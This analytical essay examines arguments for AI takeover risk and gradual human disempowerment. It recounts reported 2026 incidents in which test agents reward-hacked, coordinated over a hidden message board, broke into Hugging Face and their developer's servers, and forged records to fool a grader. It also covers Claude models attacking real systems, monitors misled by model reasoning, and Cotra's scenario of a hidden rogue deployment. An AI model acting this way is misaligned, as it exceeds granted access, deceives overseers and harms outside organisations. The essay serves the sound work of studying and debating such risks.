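The off-switch problem is that a machine with the wrong aims may resist being switched off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates it with a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it is switched off. A system with a fixed aim therefore has a reason to keep people away from the switch, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

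Russell also helped propose a solution. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues imagine a robot that is trying to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose it sees a 60 percent chance that the person would welcome the action, which is then worth 10, and a 40 percent chance that the action would be a mistake, worth minus 10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Proposing the action is worth 6 on average, because the person will allow it if it is good and block it if it is bad. Here the robot gains from having an off switch because the person knows whether the action is good and the robot doesn't.

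This depends on the person being a good judge. Let p be the chance that the action is good and e the chance that the person makes the wrong call. With the same payoffs, proposing is worth 10(p − e) and acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1), so the robot does better to wait only when e is less than 1 − p, meaning that the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99 percent sure should therefore act without asking an overseer who is wrong 2 percent of the time. Superhuman AI might often be more confident in its own judgment than in its overseers', perhaps with good reason. The scheme also assumes a robot that is trying to do what the person wants, and under premise 2 some systems won't be.

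Developers in 2026 mostly use a blunter method. They reward a model for answers and actions that look good, penalise it for those that look bad, and test the result. This works well enough for everyday use. A chatbot will refuse to design a poison even for an employee of the company that made it. But training acts on behaviour that the trainers can see, and tests only show how a system behaves during testing. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were more often telling tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in the tests. This falls short of Bostrom's treacherous turn, since a model can recognise a test without planning anything, but it makes good test results less reassuring.

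The best objection to premise 3 is that people fix technologies by trial and error, and AI allows many trials. Early systems fail in small, visible ways, developers learn from the failures, and the next system is safer. AI may also speed up this process. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how much of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers could be closed. Two people closed about 23 percent of it in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing. If results like this hold up, supervision might improve as fast as the systems that need supervising.

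This result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. A deeper weakness is that people can learn by trial and error only from failures they survive and can see. A system that behaved well until it could win would produce no small failures to learn from. Developers who notice a problem still have to act on it while their rivals carry on. Anthropic thinks it would probably be good to slow AI development if that could be done effectively, but says that a pause by one company would mostly change who is in front. Other companies would be hard to monitor, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

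### From ability to power

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems no better than skilled people would be enough to defeat humanity, because there would be so many of them. They would not need to invent weapons or methods of manipulation that people can't imagine, as a superintelligence does in the usual story. Developers use far more computing power to train a system than to run one copy of it, and once they have trained the first human-level system, they can use the same machines to run it. For example, if training takes 10^30 calculations and a copy needs 10^14 per second, or about 3 × 10^21 per year, the computing power used for training could run some 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's own estimate is several hundred million, which is more than a hundred times the personnel of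 the US armed forces and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more machines.

Karnofsky expects that people would largely put these systems in a strong position themselves, because it would be profitable. Companies would use AI throughout the economy, perhaps including in robots and military drones. Hostile systems would behave well and wait, as most people do before a revolution. To avoid being shut down, they could pay or threaten people to rent servers for them, or fake the records on a company's own machines so that everything looked normal. He is therefore not much reassured by people's ability to unplug a server. He also doesn't think that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check, because they might side with each other against people.

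The estimate of 300 million looks less impressive at current prices. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026). A million people using AI at that rate would cost $2.4 billion a day. Developers have also learned to get better answers by using more computing power each time a model runs, which reduces the number of copies they can run. But the argument could still hold if the estimate were a hundred times too high, because that would leave the equivalent of three million skilled workers working around the clock. The cost of a given level of ability will also probably fall.

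Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think this argument rests on a more basic mistake. Their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are hardly more intelligent by nature than their ancestors were thousands of years ago, but tools and institutions have made them vastly more powerful. The fair comparison is therefore between AI and people who also have AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider chess a misleading guide, because performance on many important tasks is limited by the world rather than by the human brain. They doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They add that companies can limit a system's power by giving it only the access it needs, keeping logs, and installing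 devices that cut it off automatically when something goes wrong. They also expect adoption to be slow.

Thorstad raises a similar problem for arguments that don't assume an intelligence explosion. Without one, rivals have time to catch up and people have time to react, so it is harder to see how one system could dominate. Ordinary abilities such as hacking, making money and influencing people would have to add up to a catastrophe, and he thinks nobody has shown in detail how they would. He notes that even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably not end humanity.

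That last comparison sets the bar too high, since a takeover doesn't require killing everyone. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and fewer than two hundred Spaniards captured the Inca emperor in the middle of a much larger army, and went on to rule millions. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that Pizarro's men were not especially clever, and that they won because of steel, horses, local allies, smallpox and a recent civil war. But the role of the allies is worrying, because the Spaniards got much of their power from people who thought helping them was a good bargain. People might likewise hand power to AI systems because they are useful.

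Intelligence is not itself power, but people often give up power in exchange for the use of it. People could use their own AI to defend against a superhuman AI, but only if their AI keeps acting in their interests. It may not do so if most systems are derived from a few models with the same flaw.

### A company that hands its research to AI agents

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give more and more of their own research to AI agents. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main code base, up from a few percent before February 2025. At OpenAI, agents now complete an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. However, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), an Argentine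 news report, relays a warning that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. Success rates range from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every key idea behind the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers worked out ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had contributed key insights. Anthropic examined 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and found that its best model proposed a better next step 64 percent of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20 percent of the time. For now, the company has an extremely productive assistant but not yet a rival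 to its best scientists. Premise 1 is already partly true inside the company, and it could become fully true there before it does anywhere else.

If people's share of the work shrinks until they mostly check what AI produces, Thorstad's bottleneck appears in practice. Agents write code faster than people can read it, and Anthropic says human review already limits its pace. The company can accept that limit or have AI do the reviewing. It has added an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website. Such a reviewer is useful, but if the same model writes and reviews the code, it may overlook the same problems in both roles.

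Training could give AI agents unintended aims. Suppose the company rewards agents for experiments that succeed, and one generation comes to value good results on the company's tests more than good research. Extra computing power and weaker restrictions would help its members get those results, even if they had no hatred of people. If this generation also prepares the data and tests for the next one, the flaw could pass to its successors and grow. Anthropic describes a possible future in which rare misalignment compounds as models build their successors, while people understand it less and less and eventually lose control.

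OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a small example of what correction involves. After the Hugging Face incident in July, in which its agents broke through their restrictions, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company restricted work on its Astra model in August because the model might have critical hacking abilities, and the computing power used for that class of models fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers then used more computing power on other models, which made up about 85 percent of the difference. People noticed the problem and acted, which counts against premise 3. But researchers kept using the company's computers for work the new rules didn't cover, and a company under pressure from its rivals would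 probably do the same.

Before the agents need to overpower anyone, they already run the training machines, maintain the monitoring software and write the reports that managers read. To control the company, they would need only to shape the next model and keep the reports looking good. Overpowering everyone outside the company is a much larger step, because a government can still cut the electricity and rival companies have their own AI. The danger rises sharply if the company sells the flawed new model to banks, ministries and armed forces before anyone finds the flaw, because those customers would then supply the allies and access that a takeover requires.

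### The premise that matters most

The argument depends most on premise 3. AI systems already have unintended aims, but these do little harm as long as people can find and remove them. The gap in ability between AI and people will probably keep growing, but it is dangerous only if correction fails. An AI's means of overpowering people also depend on correction failing, because they consist largely of access that people grant and could take back if they noticed the problem in time.

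It is also the least settled of the four premises. Yudkowsky and Soares would disagree, since they regard failure as almost certain with present methods, and so would Thorstad, who thinks the growth assumptions behind premise 1 are the weak point. But public evidence on premise 1 is growing, whereas evidence on correction is inevitably one-sided, because OpenAI can count the problems it caught in 2026 but no one can count the ones that everybody missed. The company says that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach an AI system that improves itself and stays aligned. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September, on the same weekend that the company described how quickly its research was speeding up, Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

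## What AI systems have already done outside their limits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in. The case offers more evidence than any other known case on whether people would notice and correct misaligned AI in time.

OpenAI published its own account in August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three investigators to whom OpenAI had given access. Both accounts rely heavily on the agents' chains of thought, the running notes a model writes while it works. Statements below about what the agents "wanted" or "believed" describe those notes, which may be incomplete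 or misleading.

### A test with impossible questions

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to break in and fetch a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Under the instructions, getting the flag any other way counted as a failure.

Some of the tasks probably had no solution. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. But the agents rarely gave up. About 95 percent of those in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using.

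Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone without internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it left off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task found a way to leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

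Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task, which would have earned them full marks. But they had read the research paper on the test and concluded that an automated grader would also check their working. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but hundreds of agents then spent days trying to fool one.

These projects were surprisingly well organised. One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others invented rules for pausing or vetoing each other's plans, and began using digital signatures after one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some risked failing their own tasks so the others could learn something, and one volunteer was told to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath".

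The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On July 10 an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and by the afternoon of July 11 most of the agents on the message board had joined in. Over roughly two days, about 700 agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in learning about the grader or reaching it, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Two-thirds also had a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared computing resources. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

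Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. While the group was breaking into computers, one agent asked whether it could send a polite email to a dataset's owner, and another vetoed this as manipulative. No agent is known to have alerted a person, and a search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that had considered it.

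### How it ended

The attack died down with little intervention from OpenAI. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. At least one of them interpreted the lockout as an overloaded service and waited.

OpenAI's staff had missed several earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported.

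- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27.** A security alert led staff to agents using a message board during a run of the same hacking test. The staff on call advised that the run need not stop.
- **July 4 to 7.** The agents' traffic crashed a shared internal service. Staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it, repaired it, and restarted the tests.
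- **July 17.** A day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

The investigation began only on July 19, when an alert about something else prompted it. By then agents had gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. The next day staff linked the two events, told Hugging Face and stopped the test. They reported that the model family had been shut down by July 23. They halted all training of the main model on July 25, and found and shut down one more version on July 29.

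OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about their plans. But OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how they would handle the next one.

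### What the investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had seven questions to answer. They worked almost entirely on the week from July 7 to July 13. Their remit excluded the earlier episodes during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 of free computing. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. They acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

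The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read. So they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often accepted the attackers' account uncritically. The investigators could not rule out that the agents had lied.

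This weakens the report's most reassuring finding, that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans". The clearest exceptions were the harmless-sounding labels agents put on malicious changes to Hugging Face's code. Agents tried much harder to deceive the imagined grader. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, they made the record show one command while the computer ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

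The finding is probably right about motive, because agents that discussed cheating the grader so freely had no evident reason to leave out a plan against people if they had one. It is much less reassuring about ability, because a forged record that fools a grader could also fool a human reader.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed the break-in.

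Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but carried on, in some runs because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

Anthropic first judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than misalignment, because Claude had apparently believed that everything was simulated. It withdrew that judgement in a longer study published in September. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect on the attack, and the model stopped only when given unambiguous proof. The researchers concluded that the model was reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever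 way let it continue, which they call biased reasoning. In a rebuilt version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

The study also found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It saw no sign of agents working together, pursuing aims beyond the task or hiding what they had done. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

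The most worrying result is that some of Anthropic's newer monitors missed the attack when run on the Mythos 5 record, because the model's notes led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. OpenAI's confidence in its own monitors depends on models honestly writing down what they are doing. A model that deceives itself, or does something like it, can get past such a monitor without intending to hide anything.

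### Counting the incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR collected them for an assessment made in February and March 2026, before the events of July, and scored each for overreach (how far the agent went beyond its task) and deception. Twenty-five cases involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs.

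METR's 44 cases are a poor measure of how common such behaviour is. METR chose 18 of the most interesting cases from its own tests and took 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's. Companies supplied the other two anonymously. A firm that publishes more about its models will therefore look worse. Manifold Security's separate list had 59 public incidents by the end of October. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose them, and that fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause.

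Rates from tests vary widely. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or one in about 23,500. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in late July, it found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one run in twelve, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The two rates are not comparable because the British tests gave agents much more freedom and involved real outside systems. How often agents misbehave seems to depend at least as much on the systems they can access as on which model they run on.

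### How close this came to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave the most alarming interpretation, speaking for herself and not for METR. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. In the earlier cases, single agents had edited a test or looked at an answer, whereas in this one more than a thousand agents had worked together for days on general methods of undermining their grader and hiding what they had done.

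Cotra also forecast that by the end of February 2027, six months after her post, the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a hidden rogue deployment, with copies running inside an AI company without its knowledge. She did not forecast a takeover by then. In her scenario, the hidden agents could recruit newer, stronger models and compromise the company's security and monitoring systems. Meanwhile, the company would hand over more of its work until the agents controlled how it built AI. They could seize hard power only later, once governments and armed forces depended on the same systems.

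Each step is plausible, but the "50%" is hard to interpret because no one has a scale that measures both cheating at a test and seizing power, and the second half may be much harder than the first. The July agents did not have to hide for months from people who were looking for them. Cotra replies that they were hardly trying to hide, and that they could easily have aimed their efforts at human investigators instead. This is a fair point about ability, but it doesn't explain why a future group would want to redirect its efforts that way.

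OpenAI gives a more ordinary explanation, describing misaligned behaviour "in an outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents happened to combine. The root cause was reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. AI systems have done this for at least a decade. Safeguards were also lower than usual. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could cut the tendency to attack outside systems in this test more than a hundredfold.

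Such a reduction would be valuable, but not enough with so many agents running. A hundredth of 700 attackers is still seven, and one agent's request for help was enough to start the message board. The word "outlier" also fits poorly with OpenAI's own evidence that probing off-limits systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, in part because training had rewarded it. The forum post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic when it isn't, and for including almost none of the models' reasoning in its technical report.

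The two readings differ little on the facts. "Ordinary cheating" is what Bostrom's instrumental convergence would look like in practice. Agents with the narrow aim of passing a test sought credentials, computing power and control of other machines because these might help. But the agents did not show the drive for self-preservation on Bostrom's list. Several gave up their own chances for the sake of the group, though a group whose members do this could still be hard to shut down.

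Marketing doesn't explain much here, though some suspicion of it is also reasonable, because a company that calls its models dangerous is implying that they are powerful. Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, outsiders read the transcripts, and many of the details are embarrassing. In late August OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company had more to gain by making the incident look small, and it set the dates that the outside investigators could cover.

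### Grading the incident

The July incident was a deviation, the mildest of the three grades on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed. The known damage is far below the upper limit for that grade, and Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they first got in. The incident would probably count as a loss of control under the EU's broader definition, since for a time nobody was reliably directing the agents.

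Persistence is the hardest part to grade. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code left by the earlier group, most of whose agents were gone by then, and used them to regain administrator access. Once staff started looking, however, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and closed 311 message areas within hours. The grade measures the harm done, so a near miss can receive the same grade as a harmless prank.

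### What has changed since February

In February, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found only early signs of the abilities that AI would need for a loss of control. New evidence has since emerged on all three conditions for such a loss: AI systems having the necessary abilities, tending to act harmfully, and being in a position to do so.

AI agents' abilities have changed most. In July, agents found previously unknown security flaws, cooperated for days without human direction and took control of their maker's own computers. They also forged parts of their own records, which goes beyond anything in METR's 44 cases. METR had judged from those cases that agents were far from able to keep a rogue deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down. The July events don't contradict that judgment, since the agents lost their access soon after people started looking, but agents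 are closer to having this ability than they were in February.

The evidence on how readily AI agents go outside their limits is mixed. Most agents that found the message board in time joined the attack, but nearly all were still trying to pass the test or help others pass it. In November Anthropic described a test called Siren, which leaves something useful just outside an agent's permitted area. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that recent Claude models looked or reached outside that area in 21 to 32 percent of cases. The rate fell to about 2 percent or less when the instructions described the boundary and its rules. The July agents, however, had clear rules about how to solve their tasks and spent days getting round them.

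Their position depended on OpenAI, which had given thousands of persistent agents days of computing time and access to a shared service with a route to the internet. OpenAI has since isolated such tests more strictly, and it now requires its more capable models to be monitored whenever they use tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. In June, the staff on call had found the agents' message board and let the test continue.

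## How people could lose control without an AI takeover

People could also lose control of their future to AI systems that follow every order, unlike the agents in the July incident, which broke rules to achieve their goals. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, these institutions will no longer need people, and much of the pressure to serve them will disappear.

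People also steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think being needed protects people more than any of these, and that this protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. Even the cruellest governments of the past needed people to staff their police and grow their food, and eventually collapsed if they could not meet people's basic needs.

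### From workers to bystanders

Someone in a rich city can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody pays for her work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and workers' pay made up around 60 percent of national output for over a century. Earlier machines took over single tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other tasks. AI that could do nearly all mental work would take over those other tasks too.

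People could lose control without anyone planning it. A firm replaces staff with AI because it costs less, and its rivals have to follow or lose business. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect large firms to begin by hiring fewer graduates. They would then cut junior staff and later managers, until in a few companies the board replaces the chief executive with AI. Meanwhile people stop training for jobs that may vanish, so AI's advantage grows even before AI improves. People may not see the change coming in their wages. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while as machines take over tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

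Once people earn less, they spend less, and firms sell to whoever still has money. People might still grow richer through shares or government payments while losing their say over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until many struggle to afford necessities even as the economy booms.

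The researcher Tom Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that somebody will own the wealth AI produces. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and can have AI invest for them. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them heavily and hand out the money. This is a good answer to the claim that everyone would lose economic power, but Davidson grants that only a small fraction of people would own much. Early wealth also doesn't guarantee later power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which started out wealthy but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

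### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas, stories and habits that compete to spread. Some, such as recipes, help the people who adopt them, and others spread at their expense. Until now both kinds have needed living people to pass them on, so a belief that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. AI can write stories, choose who sees them and, increasingly, read them, so an idea could spread even if it only harmed people.

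An early and fairly harmless example is "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers covered them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies then took on the character after a few lines of prompting.

Davidson expects consumers to keep culture in check, because those who choose what helps them will visibly do well and others will copy them. Kulveit replied in a comment on Davidson's post that culture creates people's tastes, so whoever produces most of it can change what consumers want. That is true, but producing most of it may not be enough. Another commenter pointed out that if 1 percent of AI-made material supported humanity's interests, it could be about as engaging as the rest, and people might prefer it. Taken alone, culture is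 probably the weakest part of the argument.

### How one loss speeds up another

Institutions can check each other, as when governments regulate markets, but they can also corrupt each other. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence lawmakers and public attitudes. A firm that profits from replacing workers can likewise lobby against rules that slow it down and pay for advertising that presents this as normal. Weaker rules then raise its profits, and it can spend more on lobbying and advertising.

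Remedies can also create problems. Suppose a government taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income. This protects people from poverty but makes them dependent on a government that no longer relies on them. If the government also regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they hear about the government. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

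People can also lose control through a single conversation with AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, counts relying on AI as disempowering when it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not really their own, but not in itself. If these people still outproduce those who work without AI, competition will reward them, and important work will increasingly depart from what people value.

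### What oil states show

Some governments already rely little on taxing their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, from "rent" in the sense of income from owning something scarce. Pobedonostsev quotes a 1970 definition of them as countries that "receive on a regular basis substantial amounts of external rent". A government that lives on oil gains little revenue from educating its people. Drago and Laine think that governments and companies living on AI profits would have equally little reason to invest in people. They call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than others.

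Resource wealth doesn't always turn out badly for citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for taxes on AI use, therefore goes too far in listing Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

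Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers' spending depends on how threatened they feel. This is concerning because AI could replace the soldiers and police whose loyalty rulers now have to worry about.

Oil has done less harm in democracies. Drago and Laine cite a study finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per person. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, add that the United States and Canada stayed democratic through their resource booms, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Malik, in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse*, thinks that writers on the Middle East overstate the role of oil, because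 aid and money sent home by migrants are harmful rents too. If Malik is right, rents other than oil can cause the curse, which makes it more plausible that AI profits could too.

Established democracies may therefore have a fair chance of escaping. But Norway gets only about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, and its companies, army and ministries still need Norwegians. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, whereas Drago and Laine expect AI to keep improving and to replace people throughout the economy and government.

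### A worked example

Imagine a country of ten million people whose government collects $200 billion a year. AI firms then take over most of the work, and the government's revenue doubles. Companies pay 11.5 percent of government revenue at the start, the 2022 average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They pay 75 percent at the end, the share of its revenue that Saudi Arabia gets from oil. The other figures are illustrative.

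| Source of revenue ($ billion a year) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on work and on what workers buy | 150 | 40 |
| Taxes on companies, in the end mostly AI firms | 23 | 300 |
| Everything else | 27 | 60 |
| Total | 200 | 400 |

The government can now afford to treat its people much better, but it has less reason to. Suppose its schools cost $20 billion a year and raise later earnings enough to bring in $30 billion in tax, a gain of $10 billion. If that revenue later shrinks in line with taxes on work, the schools bring in $8 billion and lose $12 billion.

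Bargaining power changes even more. At first, a month-long strike by every worker in the country costs the government $12.5 billion, about 6 percent of its annual revenue. Afterwards it costs $3.3 billion, less than 1 percent. If five AI firms of equal size pay the $300 billion, losing one of them costs the government $60 billion a year, more than it would lose if nobody worked for a whole year.

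Foreign ownership makes it harder to tax AI profits. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which a foreign owner takes part of the AI profits home and the supply of AI responds to tax. Taxing the profits still brings a net benefit in the model, but it now has a cost.

The ten million people can still vote, and they can keep the schools open if their votes decide how the government spends the $400 billion.

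### Would AI advisers warn people?

Davidson thinks gradual change is easier to handle than a sudden takeover, because people can watch it happen and ask AI about it. If developers learn to make AI truthful, leaders would have extremely able advisers to warn them if they were heading for disaster. Davidson adds that cooperation is easier because only a few states and companies lead in AI and they deal with each other repeatedly.

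Warnings work best when acting on them requires little sacrifice. Governments acted to save the ozone layer, but despite decades of good warnings about climate change, they have done much less than scientists advised. Slowing the adoption of AI would cost countries money and weaken their militaries, so it looks more like the climate problem.

An adviser loyal to its user may also be bad for everyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated an AI assistant that helped one person while another was present. When the assistant worked out and pursued its user's goal, the bystander lost power in as many as 96 percent of the simulated settings. When it tried to increase its user's power to act, the figure was as low as 27 percent. These are toy worlds, but they show that faithfully helping each user does not necessarily help people in general.

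Advice can weaken even the person who receives it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures this as

disempowerment = V(alone) − E[V(with adviser)]

where V(alone) is what the person could have achieved without the adviser and E[V(with adviser)] is what they can expect after relying on it for some time. Both use the goals the person had at the start. Someone who could have reached 10 alone and now expects 7 has lost 3. Under one technical assumption, the person's guaranteed result if they ignore the advice falls as the adviser's influence grows, much as a driver who has followed a satnav for years may be lost without it. The model leaves out advice that changes what people want, which is what Kulveit fears from culture.

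Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view. In his scenario, about twenty AI companies compete in several rival blocs. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering AI that is truthful on awkward subjects. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, for example that an AI which wants paperclips has as good a claim to resources as anyone. Davidson found this coherent but unlikely, because fairly well-aligned AI would probably help to fix its own flaws, while badly misaligned AI might seek power, which is the ordinary takeover scenario. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees, and in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* he calls gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if every AI system is aligned with its user and developer.

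### Votes without economic weight

Pensioners keep political power after they stop working, but this may not hold in a society where nearly everyone has stopped. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, partly because they vote in large numbers. But those pensioners live among workers who pay much of the tax and expect to be old one day. There has never been a country where nearly everyone was a pensioner and a handful of firms paid for everything. A commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that living on savings is also riskier, because a pensioner who loses their pension may starve, while a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living.

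Kulveit warns that people could end up like the British king. The tax office still collects money in his name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. Others replied that kings did not lose their power quietly, and that Charles I was beheaded along the way. This is a good reply to the idea that power slips away unnoticed, but it is less comforting for voters, because Charles had a formal right to rule and lost to people with more real power.

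Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that the law can hold AI to account at all, arguing that the categories "legal" and "illegal" cannot apply to autonomous AI, which is not a legal person and does not respond to punishment. This seems too strong, because courts can punish the people and companies that own and use AI. The practical obstacles are more serious. Companies cross borders more easily than regulators do, and governments buy surveillance and security tools from the firms they are supposed to regulate.

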